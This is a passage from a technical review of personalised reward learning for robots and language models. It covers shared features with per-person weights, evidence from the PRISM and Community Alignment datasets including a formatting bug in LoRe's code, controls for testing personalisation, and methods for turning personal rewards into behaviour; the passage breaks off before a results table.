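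Pairs with equal features can distinguish a missing feature from careless answers. Suppose Emma sees the same such pair ten times, in random order, and doesn't remember her earlier answers. Under the model, she has a 1 in 512 chance of picking the same recording every time, whatever her weights and however careful she is. A careless person would give mixed answers, so if Emma does pick the same recording every time, some feature is almost certainly missing.

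A system that chooses its own questions will not run this test, because a pair with equal features has zero expected information and PReF gives it a score of zero. The methods that learn a person's weights fastest therefore avoid the questions that would reveal a missing feature. Including a few questions with equal features would help detect missing features but slow learning slightly.

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls this a feature trace. The feature should decrease steadily along the trace, so a trace of ten states gives 45 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from such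 traces, and the robot adds it to its list and estimates its weight. In tests with a physical arm and with people using a simulator, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found that this took less data than learning a whole reward from the raw state, and that the result worked better in new situations. The raw state still has to contain the relevant information, so a robot with no microphone or other evidence of noise couldn't learn Emma's feature this way.

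Sometimes the feature map includes a feature, but the person's demonstrations reveal little about how much it matters to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, names them and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while further demonstrations without any guidance made it worse by 0.018.

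*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, uses comparisons instead. Its prior keeps what was learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, is neutral about the neglected ones, and holds the weights of apparently irrelevant features near zero. In simulation, this prior did 13% better than the standard method after five comparisons, and 31% better in the most favourable case. In a study with 12 people, the prior improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. But answers that focus on one feature don't show how much it matters relative to the others. In simulations where one feature had been neglected, results with this guidance peaked early and then declined.

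Both user studies assigned participants their preferences and identified the neglected feature for the robot, so they tested communication more than the discovery of personal tastes. The methods also need an initial list of candidate features. When the list includes irrelevant ones, the earlier method asks GPT-5.2 which features a typical person would consider necessary, and drops the rest. This avoids pointless questions, but it could remove the feature that makes Emma unusual.

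### Raters who want the same mixture

A feature map can also lack a feature that is present in its input. Suppose the network receives both speed and distance, but every rater values them in the same ratio as Ana. Their choices then depend only on one mixture, speed + 0.5 × distance, so the model can fit them without learning the two separately. If the developer specifies two features, the comparisons don't determine what the second one measures.

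A new user, Ben, has weights of (0.2, 1.5). If the only useful feature is the raters' mixture, the system can scale that mixture for him or reverse its sign, but it can't change the ratio within it. With unlimited answers about the three recordings, the best weight for him is about −0.06. Every prediction is then between 43% and 57%, although Ben picks τ2 over τ1 75% of the time. More answers from Ben would only confirm that his weight on the mixture should be close to zero.

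Unlike Emma's case, which needs a new measurement, Ben's needs more varied raters, whose choices would push the network to separate the two features. This need for varied raters is what the diversity condition in Park and colleagues' theory means in practice.

Another option is to learn features without the raters' comparisons. PREC, the method in *Toward Deployable Personalization in Robotics*, learns a description of trajectories from recorded situations and actions alone, then uses people's ratings of good or bad to learn a reward for each group with similar tastes. Such a description could include distance from people even if no rater cared about it separately. In simulated locomotion tasks with sparse and noisy ratings, PREC served the population better overall than one policy for everyone or one per person.

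The weakness of this approach is that the largest physical differences between trajectories may not be the ones people care about. Dennler and colleagues therefore use what people choose to explore. Their 25 participants could browse up to a hundred robot behaviours at a time and try out any that looked interesting. The training procedure takes two behaviours from the same group (both tried or both ignored), A and P, and one from the other group, N. It then reduces

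max(D(A, P) − D(A, N) + α, 0)

where D is the squared distance between two behaviours' features and α is a safety margin. If D(A, P) = 4, D(A, N) = 3 and α = 1, the loss is 2. It reaches zero once N is farther from A than P is, by at least the margin. The best feature maps learned this way beat the alternatives in the tests on new people described earlier. Browsing gives developers evidence about what people notice before anyone answers a comparison, but that evidence still comes only from the people who took part.

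### Thresholds, vetoes and changing tastes

A weighted sum can represent many non-linear preferences if the features themselves are non-linear. Suppose Ben wants the robot to stay away from people but stops caring beyond 2 metres. The feature min(distance, 2), computed at each step, represents this preference. If other people have different limits, the map needs several such features. A limit of 2.5 metres can be approximated with equal weights on min(distance, 2) and min(distance, 3), because their average is always within 0.25 metres of min(distance, 2.5). But each extra feature adds a weight to estimate for every new person.

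A reward network may still fail to learn a preference that its feature map could represent. In the itch-scratching task, a successful scratch requires touching the right place, moving far enough from the previous contact and not pressing too hard. Tien and colleagues gave the network all the relevant measurements, more data and more capacity, and removed the irrelevant inputs, but it still didn't learn a usable reward. Performance improved sharply once they added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

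A veto is harder to represent. Suppose Ana would never accept a robot that bumps into someone, whatever its speed. A negative weight on contacts is enough only if the other features have a limited range, as with the developer's fixed penalty. If those features can add at most 10 points, a weight of −17 leaves at most a 0.1% chance that she picks the robot that makes one more contact.

Even when a large enough weight would act as a veto, it is hard to learn from a few answers. Suppose Ana sees ten pairs that differ only in whether the robot bumps into someone once, and she rejects the option with the bump every time. With the usual penalty on long weight vectors (β = 1), her estimated weight on contacts is only about −1.6. Her weight on speed is 1, so two extra units of speed would outweigh a collision. Asking people about vetoes directly and enforcing them as rules is therefore safer.

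Preferences that depend on the situation are more common. *P-GenRM* (2026) argues that most personalised methods reduce a person's preferences to fixed evaluation rules and miss how those preferences vary between scenarios. Its reward model writes a persona and a set of criteria before judging an answer.

A weighted sum can also represent preferences that depend on the kind of prompt, within limits. Suppose prompts fall into k kinds, such as factual questions and requests for advice, and a person has different weights for each kind. The feature map can repeat each of its d features k times and set every copy to zero except the one for the current kind of prompt. The reward is still a weighted sum, now with d × k weights. Eight features and four kinds of prompt make 32 weights, so each person has to make roughly four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

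If the situation affects everyone in the same way, the shared map can represent its effect without extra personal weights. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) give the example of a robot whose distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. They learn a "calibrated" version of each feature by showing someone two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects that feature, with "equally" as a possible answer. The calibrated distance feature should have the same value whether the robot is two steps or ten steps from a cold stove.

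In simulation, rewards built on calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten comparisons, they were up to 15% more accurate. But learning the features took another 100 comparisons, so the saving is greatest when many people can share them. In a study with 12 people, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that participants differed in how they thought the situation should matter. A person who disagrees with the shared calibration would have to teach the robot their own.

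No feature of the trajectory can represent a taste that changes over time. If Ana prefers τ1 this year and τ2 next year, the trajectories and their features are the same in both years, so her weights have to change. One simple solution is to multiply each answer's term in the log-likelihood by 0.9 for every newer answer. In the long run, all her answers together then count as much as about ten undiscounted ones. This lets the fit follow Ana's changes but limits how precisely her weights can be estimated, so it works better with few features than with many.

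### Who is left out

Emma's problem comes from the choice of measurements and Ben's from the choice of raters. If 5% of a population shares a taste, the chance that a random sample of m raters includes nobody with that taste is 0.95^m. That is 54% for 12 raters, 28% for 25 and 13% for 40, which are the sizes of several groups in the studies described so far.

Including one or two raters who care about a distinction may not be enough for the feature map to represent it. When the number of features is limited, fitting favours those that explain the most choices, so the map can leave out a distinction that matters to only ten raters in a thousand.

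Large datasets reduce the problem, but researchers often filter them. The PRISM dataset has participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has 15,000 participants from five countries. To analyze Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues kept only the English data and people with at least 50 usable comparisons, then sampled 200 of those people to limit computation. These choices are reasonable for a statistical test, but a company that learned its features this way would leave out everyone who used another language or had too few usable comparisons.

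A high average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a few users. If the model predicts 80% of choices correctly for 95% of users but only 50% for the other 5%, whose preferences it can't represent, the average is still 78.5%. Developers would have to check each person's accuracy to notice. Even then, low accuracy could mean that the person answers inconsistently, so developers would need to repeat some questions to find out.

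To learn features, developers should recruit extra people with unusual needs, such as wheelchair users or people sensitive to noise, because a preference has to appear often enough in the data to affect the fit. But to estimate how well the system serves the whole population, they need a random sample or must reweight the results to match that population.

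## What tests on real people's preferences show

Researchers set a simulated user's preferences with a formula or prompt, so tests on simulated users don't show whether shared features and personal weights describe real people. Most of the evidence on that question comes from two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment.

### Who took part and what they judged

PRISM contains 8,011 live conversations between its 1,500 participants and 21 language models, often about questions of values. Several models answered a participant's message, and the participant scored each answer from 0 to 100. Researchers turn these scores into comparisons, for example by pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

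PRISM has few comparisons from each person. Bose and colleagues had fewer than four per person to learn from, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (VRF) had about nine. Participants also judged different prompts and answers, so researchers can't look up how often two people disagree about the same pair.

Community Alignment has ten times as many participants. Its designers sampled the candidate answers so that they differ from one another, and some participants made hundreds of comparisons. The 200 people Eldagla and colleagues studied had a median of 225 comparisons.

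A third dataset, PersonalLLM, uses simulated users. It has 10,402 prompts, each with eight answers from leading language models, and each comparison pairs the answers with the highest and lowest reward for a simulated user. Each user weighs ten reward models, and in the most diverse setting almost all of the weight falls on one of them. Since these users fit a shared feature map by construction, good results on PersonalLLM show only that a method can recover this structure when it exists. The tests in which Barreto and colleagues treated a left-out reward model as a new user don't test real people's preferences either, and neither do PReF's results on PRISM, for which GPT-4o made the choices.

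### The volunteer study

Shenfeld and colleagues also asked 28 volunteers to judge answers that PReF had chosen for them. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The features came from the earlier experiment in which GPT-4o simulated 84 users.

Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers each. PReF selected the first 15 pairs and estimated the volunteer's weights from their choices. The other 15, with randomly selected prompts, tested the result. Volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

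In the test half, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary reply, limited to a paragraph, and the other was a personalised revision of it. GPT-4o wrote many revisions in random combinations of styles, and PReF picked the one with the highest reward under the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

The interval is about twice as wide as it would have been if the 420 test choices had been independent, which suggests that the volunteers differed a good deal in how much they liked the personalised answers. A histogram of their individual results, which covers 25 people instead of 28, is consistent with this. Some picked the personalised answer almost every time, while others had almost no preference.

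The study had no control that used another person's weights. If most of the volunteers like engaging answers, PReF would learn this from each person's fifteen choices and give nearly everyone engaging answers. The volunteers would be happier with the results, but a single weight vector could have served them all.

Revision is a second possible explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues always produced the personalised answer by revising the ordinary one, to keep the two similar in other respects, so only the personalised answers had an extra round of editing. Testing revisions chosen with a different volunteer's weights would have dealt with both problems. If those had also won 67% of the time, the personal weights would have contributed nothing, whereas if they had won 55%, most of the advantage would have been personal.

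The result shows that features learned from simulated users can help a system choose answers that real people like better than GPT-4o's default, but it can't tell us how much of the improvement depended on knowing who was asking.

### LoRe's accuracies and a formatting error

Bose and colleagues reported much larger gains on real people's choices. They split 1,286 PRISM participants equally into raters and new people. Their method, LoRe, had a held-out accuracy of 71.0% for both groups, while a pooled reward model reached 64.0% for raters and 61.0% for new people.

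The LoRe experiments also used the Reddit summarisation data, which has far more choices per person. Removing workers with fewer than 50 comparisons left 40, with an average of 4,000 each. Twenty of them supplied 100 or 150 comparisons each for training, and the other 20 supplied 50 each for adaptation. LoRe beat the pooled model here too, by two to six points.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, it correctly predicted about 98% of held-out choices because of a formatting error. The code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer appeared in the model's input with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. The reward model could identify the rejected answer by this punctuation. The held-out comparisons had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't expose it. All the learned features also converged on the punctuation,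 which left no other differences for the personal weights to act on.

Once both answers had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues also fixed a second error, in LoRe's optional penalty for keeping its features close to the existing model's reward. The code had used an unrelated column of numbers from inside the network instead of the weights that compute the reward.

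According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the formatting bug had affected their published accuracies, but it is unclear how. The published accuracy for PRISM is 71%, not 98%. A pooled model trained on the same text could have used the brackets just as easily, yet its published accuracy was 62.5% across both groups. The published table may come from a different version of the code.

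VRF's developers provide an independent check, because they ran LoRe themselves, with a different language model underneath. These are the accuracies for new people in both papers:

| Dataset | Pooled, published | LoRe, published | Pooled, re-run | LoRe, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons per rater | 60.0% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per rater | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
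| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |

The ten-point advantage on PRISM disappears in the re-run. On the Reddit data LoRe keeps a small lead, which is some evidence of personal differences among these workers. But in both papers the lead shrinks by more than half when raters supply 150 comparisons instead of 100. If the whole lead came from differences in taste, more data shouldn't let the pooled model catch up so quickly, so part of the lead may come from how well each method works with a small training set. The Reddit workers were also applying criteria the researchers had given them, so their differences may come from how they read the instructions.

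### Replacing personal weights with the average

Reward Basis Decomposition splits each person's weights into the population's weights and a personal deviation, so Eldagla and colleagues could measure what the deviations contribute. After fitting the model, they set every deviation to zero, which gave everyone the population's weights, and measured the change in accuracy.

The main test used the 200 people from Community Alignment, one to 20 features, and five random seeds. Validation and testing used whole held-out conversation turns, which left roughly 135 comparisons per person for fitting, or about 17 for each weight in a model with eight features.

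The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67.0%. The personal terms contributed none of that improvement. Including them changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. With the formatting corrected, LoRe predicted only 61% of the held-out choices, worse than the existing model. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so it had mostly memorised them.

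Too strong a penalty on deviations could hide personal differences. The researchers tried nine penalty settings, and even with no penalty, the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also found no benefit among the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

Adapting to new people gave the same answer. The researchers fitted the model to 140 people, froze the features and the common weights, and estimated deviations for the other 60:

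| Answers from each new person | Population weights | Adapted weights | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the population weights. Those weights did help new people, since the existing reward model predicted only 63.8% of their choices.

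The researchers also compared how accurately they could predict a person's choices using that person's own weights and using those of another randomly chosen person. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the difference in accuracy was about zero. The volunteer study lacked this control, though here it was applied to choices people had already made, not to newly written answers.

People in Community Alignment seem to share many preferences. When the researchers split 941 participants into two halves and fitted a population direction to each, the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. But these shared preferences may be specific to the dataset. A population direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, worse than the existing reward model. The two datasets differ in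 their participants, prompts and answers, and any of these differences could explain the lower accuracy.

### Would the method have noticed personal tastes?

A result of zero means little unless the method can detect personal tastes when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues checked this in two ways.

The first check used the 60 simulated users described earlier. On one split of the data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Using another user's direction instead of their own lowered accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points over four random seeds.

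In the second check, the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. They picked a direction in the embedding and divided the participants into two groups with opposite preferences along it. In each real pair of answers, they replaced the existing difference along that direction with an artificial one that matched the preference of the participant's group. With 15 pairs per person, the personal model's held-out accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial difference to 83% with it. So PRISM has enough comparisons per person for the method to find a preference of this kind.

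However, the planted preference was very strong, at half the typical distance between the embeddings of two answers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the difference between two answers along a random direction is usually about 1/64 of the distance between them, so the planted difference was about 32 times larger than a natural one. The published results include one other strength, which is eight times higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show how weak a preference the method can detect.

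Both checks also assumed that the embedding contains what people care about. The researchers calculated the simulated users' choices from the embedding and planted the PRISM preference directly in it. Real tastes might depend on something the embedding leaves out, or on a non-linear combination of its numbers, which the method's linear deviations can't represent. Eldagla and colleagues used a single frozen embedding from a reward model trained to predict one common reward. Barreto and colleagues' experiment with pooled features suggests that such a network may discard much of what people disagree about.

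Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Of the three people comparing robots, Ana picks τ1 over τ2 82% of the time and Carla 55% of the time. A model with these probabilities would predict τ1 for both, and so would a model that gave both the same probability above 50%. The two models would have the same accuracy on that pair but different log-likelihoods.

An average over 200 people can also hide a few who benefit. If personal weights raised accuracy by 20 points for one person in a hundred, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the same as the variation between fits. The ± figures measure only that variation, not how much the result might change with a different 200 people.

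Eldagla and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to what this method could recover from these data. Their results don't show that individual preferences are absent. Still, the Community Alignment result is hard to attribute to a shortage of data, because 135 comparisons per person should have been enough to find large, simple differences in taste if they had been present in the embedding.

### A small gain on PRISM

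VRF is the main counterexample among methods tested on real choices. Its accuracy on PRISM, averaged over raters and new people, was 61.8%, against 60.1% for a pooled model. Accuracy varied by only 0.3 to 0.9 points between random seeds, so this small lead is probably not due to chance in a single run. VRF adjusts the entire language model while learning its features, which could let it capture preferences that a frozen embedding misses.

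But VRF's lead may not come from learning individual preferences. VRF trains with a modified loss that gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, its accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model's. Removing the term that keeps the shared preference types apart had the same effect. Both components could make training more effective even if everyone had similar tastes.

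VRF's lead over PAL, the next best method in this test, was largest when each new person had supplied only one comparison, which also raises doubts about what the lead shows. One comparison provides very little information about a person. The developers attribute the larger lead to VRF's use of patterns learned from other people. That is plausible, but a better model of what people have in common would produce the same result.

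The published tests of VRF lack a control that would be easy to run. VRF's encoder takes a person's earlier comparisons as input, so a researcher could substitute someone else's and see whether accuracy falls.

A better pooled model can also produce a gain of this size. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained pooled models of two sizes on PRISM comparisons and tested them on 278 people who had supplied no training data. The model with seven billion parameters reached 64.0%, about three points more than the one with half a billion. These figures aren't directly comparable with VRF's because the two papers built their comparisons differently, but they suggest that a small lead over one pooled model is weak evidence for personalisation.

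### People who score high and people who score low

Raj also found clear individual differences in PRISM, but mostly of another kind. PEBS doesn't learn features or change the reward model. It predicts the scores that people gave, using two numbers per person:

score = a_h × r(τ) + b_h

The offset b_h is higher for people who give generous scores, and the slope a_h is higher for people who spread their scores widely. A few ratings give only a rough estimate of either number, so PEBS moves each estimate towards the population average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

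τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² here stands for how much the true values vary between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Suppose the average offset is 50, offsets vary between people with a variance of 100, and Ana's ratings suggest an offset of 70. If V is 100, her own estimate gets half the weight and the result is 60. With more ratings, V might fall to 25, and the result would be 66.

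On 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS reduced the typical error of the predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. The improvement was 7.6% when Raj fitted PEBS to people's earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, so their rating habits seem fairly stable. PEBS needed about five ratings from a person to do better than treating them as average, and with three it did worse.

Most of the gain came from adjusting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. This benefit appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they no longer matched the answers. It therefore reflects how generously people score, regardless of the answer. The slopes added about one percentage point to the reduction.

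The personal adjustment doesn't help predict which of two answers someone prefers. The offset cancels when the same person scores both answers, and a positive slope leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with and without the adjustment. Only one participant had a negative slope, and it was just slightly below zero.

A slope may still reflect taste. If Ben's preferences were mostly unrelated to the pooled reward, his scores would barely follow it and his slope would be close to zero. But a low slope could equally mean that Ben uses only the middle of the scale. Ratings alone are no better than comparisons at showing which explanation is right, and in either case PEBS would rank answers for him in the same order as for everyone else.

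Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel the training comparisons, then trained new language models on them. Accuracy on people whose data was not used in training rose by 9 points for one model and 13 for another. These gains are large, but they can't come from fitting personal taste, because the models had no data about these people. If the result holds up, it supports removing scoring habits from the data before learning a reward for everyone.

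Raj reports that P-GenRM, the reward model that writes a persona and criteria before judging an answer, predicts PRISM scores better than PEBS does. Because the comparison measures errors in scores, P-GenRM's advantage could come from ordering each person's answers better or from better predicting how high that person tends to score.

### Controls for a convincing test

A convincing test would compare each person's own weights with the population's weights and with another person's weights. The population's weights have to come from a model with the same features, loss and amount of tuning, since otherwise a gain from better training could be mistaken for an effect of personalisation. The comparison with another person's weights checks whether the gain depends on information about that particular person. For methods such as VRF or VPL, the equivalent is to give the encoder another person's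 earlier choices.

The researchers would also need to measure how much personal tastes differ. They would have many people judge the same pairs, and have each person judge some pairs twice, far enough apart to forget the first answer. Suppose people repeat their own choice 80% of the time. If two different people also agree 80% of the time, they differ no more than each person does from their own earlier answers, and personal weights can add little. If two people agree only 65% of the time, their tastes do differ. The PRISM and Community Alignment results described above do not include this calculation, so it is unclear how close an accuracy of 63% or 67% is to the best possible.

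Planted preferences should range from strong to barely detectable. Researchers should define at least some of them by properties of the text, as Barreto and colleagues did with their formulas, rather than by directions in the embedding the model will use. Researchers can then use the weakest planted preference the method can find to interpret a result of zero.

The bracket error in LoRe's data shows why the data need a separate check. Eldagla and colleagues randomly swapped the labels in their corrected data, but this test would not have caught the error, because the punctuation would have been swapped along with the answers. A better check is to train a simple model on only punctuation, length and layout and see how well it predicts people's choices. Accuracy higher than the rate at which people repeat their own choices is also a warning sign.

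The results should include log-likelihood as well as accuracy, and a breakdown by person. Raj's analysis is a useful example because it calculates its main interval by resampling people instead of individual ratings, and it reports that PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of participants.

For newly written answers, the most direct test is to show each person two answers produced after the same number of revisions, one chosen with their own weights and the other with somebody else's. The difference is likely to be smaller than that between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default. If people truly preferred their own version 55% of the time, a study would need about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. That is roughly 50 people making 15 comparisons each, nearly twice as many as in the volunteer study. The study would need to be larger still if some people benefit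 much more than others.

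## From a personal reward to personal behaviour

Ana's weights have no effect until a system uses them to choose its outputs. Ordinary RLHF would train a policy on her reward, but a company with a million users can't afford a million training runs. Cheaper methods use the same trained models for everyone and apply each user's weights afterwards.

### Choosing the best of n candidates

The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the feature map turns each one into d numbers, and the system returns the answer with the highest w_h · φ(τ). If the candidates are the three recordings of the robot, Ana gets τ3, with a reward of 6.5, and Ben gets τ2, with a reward of 3.2. This method needs no training beyond learning the reward, and a change in someone's weights takes effect with the next answer.

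Choosing the best of n answers requires generating n answers instead of one and scoring them all. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found that scoring the candidates with an eight-billion-parameter reward model takes about as much computation as generating them. The benefit grows slowly with n. If the candidates' rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 is 2.2 above it. If the policy never generates the kind of answer someone wants, no choice of weights can select it.

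Barreto and colleagues tested the method on their formula-based users. Two Gemma 2 models each generated 20 answers to every test prompt. The researchers selected one answer with the personal model, which had 32 features and weights fitted to 30 comparisons, and one with the pooled model, then used the user's formula to determine which was better. The personal model's answer won more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates, up to all 40. Because the comparison used the user's formula rather than the learned reward, an answer couldn't win just because the personal model rated it highly.

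Ma and colleagues got a less encouraging result with up to 64 candidates. They compared each pick with a reference text for that user, such as the headline or tweet they actually wrote. A perfect selector kept finding closer matches as the pool grew. The best of four general-purpose reward models captured at most 23% of that gain, and on two of the nine datasets its pick was worse than a single sample.

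On three of the datasets, they also tested PReF, LoRe and other personal reward models, and ran a control that most earlier tests lacked, in which each user was given someone else's fitted parameters. This changed the overlap with the reference text by at most 0.08 points out of 100. The researchers attribute the small change to the user's profile, which was in the language model's prompt when it wrote every candidate, so the candidates were already personalised.

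### Steering while the model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reward-guided decoding brings the personal reward into each of these choices. For every likely next token v, the system computes

score(v) = log π(v | text so far) + λ · w_h · φ(text so far, v)

and writes the token with the highest score. The number λ sets how much the reward counts against the model's own judgement. Suppose a letter could begin with "Hi", which the model gives a probability of 0.6, or "Dear", with 0.3. The difference in log probability is 0.69. If "Dear" scores one point higher on formality and λ is 1, a user whose weight on formality is 0.5 gets "Hi" and a user whose weight is 1 gets "Dear".

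The system writes only one answer, but it has to score several possible continuations at every step. It also uses the reward model to score unfinished text, although people compared complete answers. An opening sentence may give little indication of whether the answer will be accurate or concise. Ma and colleagues built a version that uses less compute by intervening only when the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. On most of their datasets, it did about as well as choosing from one to four complete answers.

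Another approach is to train a specialised policy for each feature in advance and mix their predictions. Suppose the training penalises drift from the original model π0 with strength c. The best policy for feature k then gives an answer y a probability proportional to π0(y) · exp(φ_k(y)/c), and the best policy for person h is

π_h(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(w_h · φ(y)/c) ∝ π0(y) · Π_k (π_k(y)/π0(y))^w_hk

So if a system could choose among complete answers, mixing the specialised policies according to the person's weights would give exactly the same policy as training on the personal reward.

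Mixing the specialists token by token is only an approximation. Suppose one opening can lead to an answer that scores 10 on humour and 0 on precision, or to one that scores 0 and 10. Another opening leads to an answer that scores 7 on both. Someone who weights the two features at 0.5 each should get the second opening, which is worth 7 to them, while the first is worth 5 at best. But the humour specialist and the precision specialist both give the first opening a higher probability, because it can lead to a 10 on their own feature, so their mixture does too.

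Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, mixed 15 to 32 specialised policies in this way. They fitted the mixing weights directly to a new user's comparisons instead of copying them from a reward. Compared with a model trained on that user's feedback, the mixture reached 83% of the performance on general questions, 88% on writing image prompts and 72% on sleep coaching, averaged over five simulated users per task. Performance dropped sharply when they kept fewer than 7, 5 and 13 specialised policies respectively. The method requires running the specialised models alongside the original for every token. They also describe a version that samples from the original model and rejects unsuitable tokens, but it becomes slow when a user's preferences are far from the original model's behaviour.

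### Merging the models themselves

Instead of mixing predictions, a developer can average the specialised models' parameters:

θ_h = Σ_k λ_k · θ_k

The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Bose and colleagues suggest this approach as the natural way to use their features, since one language model per feature is enough for any weight vector.

Which λ to use is an open question. *The Missing Coefficients* sets λ equal to the person's estimated reward weights, explicitly assuming that a person's reward weights are also the best merging weights for them. The mathematics of neural networks does not guarantee this. Averaging the parameters of a humorous model and a precise one may produce a model that is neither humorous nor precise. The merged model also depends on how the developer happened to describe the features, because replacing φ with Rφ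 changes what each specialised model learns to maximise, even though it changes no one's reward.

The paper's experiments suggest the assumption is good enough to be useful. The researchers selected six pairs of simulated personas, and in every pair, each persona preferred the model merged with its own weights to the model merged with the other persona's. With 100 answers per persona, the merged models also beat a best-of-eight selection in 83% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 68% for image captions and 57% for stories.

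They lost to models fine-tuned separately on each persona's choices, winning only 38%, 8% and 36% of those comparisons, so avoiding a training run for each person led to worse results on these tasks. Merging with coefficients that could be negative, fitted with a method adapted from Chow and colleagues, did better still in two of the three tasks, but that version also combined the parameters slightly differently.

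### Successor features for agents

A robot usually can't produce forty complete trajectories and pick one, because it has to act before it knows how people will respond. But it can learn what each policy in a small library tends to do. Write ψ(π) for the average features of the trajectories that policy π produces. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the average reward for person h is

E[w_h · φ(τ)] = w_h · E[φ(τ)] = w_h · ψ(π)

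Evaluating a known policy for a new person therefore takes d multiplications and no new experience. Suppose the delivery robot has three policies:

| Policy | Average speed and distance features | Value for Ana | Value for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (6, 1) | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Balanced | (3.5, 1.8) | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Careful | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The robot should use the fast policy for Ana and the balanced one for Ben. It can do better by switching between policies along the way. This requires successor features, which are the expected future features of each action in each situation under each stored policy. At every step, the robot computes the dot product of w_h with the successor features for each action and policy, and takes the action with the highest value. If the successor features are exact, the result is at least as good for that person as the best policy in the library. Barreto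 and colleagues have this kind of method in mind when they say that a system could act on new weights immediately.

Training the library and learning its successor features takes a lot of computation, but the amount doesn't depend on the number of users. The method fails when no policy in the library comes close to what someone wants. Averages can also hide rare events. A policy that bumps into someone on one trip in a hundred averages 0.01 contacts per trip, so a penalty of 10 points per contact lowers its value by only 0.1. For language models, Chow and colleagues tried a decoding method inspired by successor features, but it did worse than mixing specialised policies.

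### Does a more accurate reward give better behaviour?

After a single answer, the system's estimate of Ana's weights was (0.47, −0.24), with the wrong sign on distance. But it still ranks the three recordings correctly, τ3 above τ1 above τ2, so its accuracy on these pairs is 100%. A fourth candidate, in which the robot moves as fast as in τ3 but keeps no distance from people, has features (6, 0). Ana's true rewards are 6.5 for τ3 and 6 for the new candidate, but the estimated rewards are 2.6 and 2.8, so the system wrongly picks the new candidate. Accuracy measures how well a reward ranks the behaviour in the test set, but steering looks for behaviour with an unusually high reward, which may not be in the test set.

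Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured how much this matters. They trained several reward models, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL, and used those that allowed it for reward-guided decoding. They measured reward accuracy, which is the usual held-out accuracy, and policy accuracy, which is how often the score used in decoding (the reward plus the language model's log probability) is higher for the answer the person chose. For one dataset, they also compared the generated text with what the person had written.

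On Reddit summaries, reward accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when the methods rank in the same order on both, was between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on the size of the language model. LoRe did well on both, with 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. Another method, which trained a small network for each user, had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of 50% to 55%, lower than that of the language model with no reward. On PRISM, the pooled reward had a higher reward accuracy than every personal method. Its accuracy on the full test set was 64.5%, compared with 62.7% for PReF, the best personal method.

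The dataset with real writing, Pref-LaMP, consists of researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. The system had to write a title for each abstract, and the researchers counted its overlap with the real title on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for the largest language model, with seven billion parameters:

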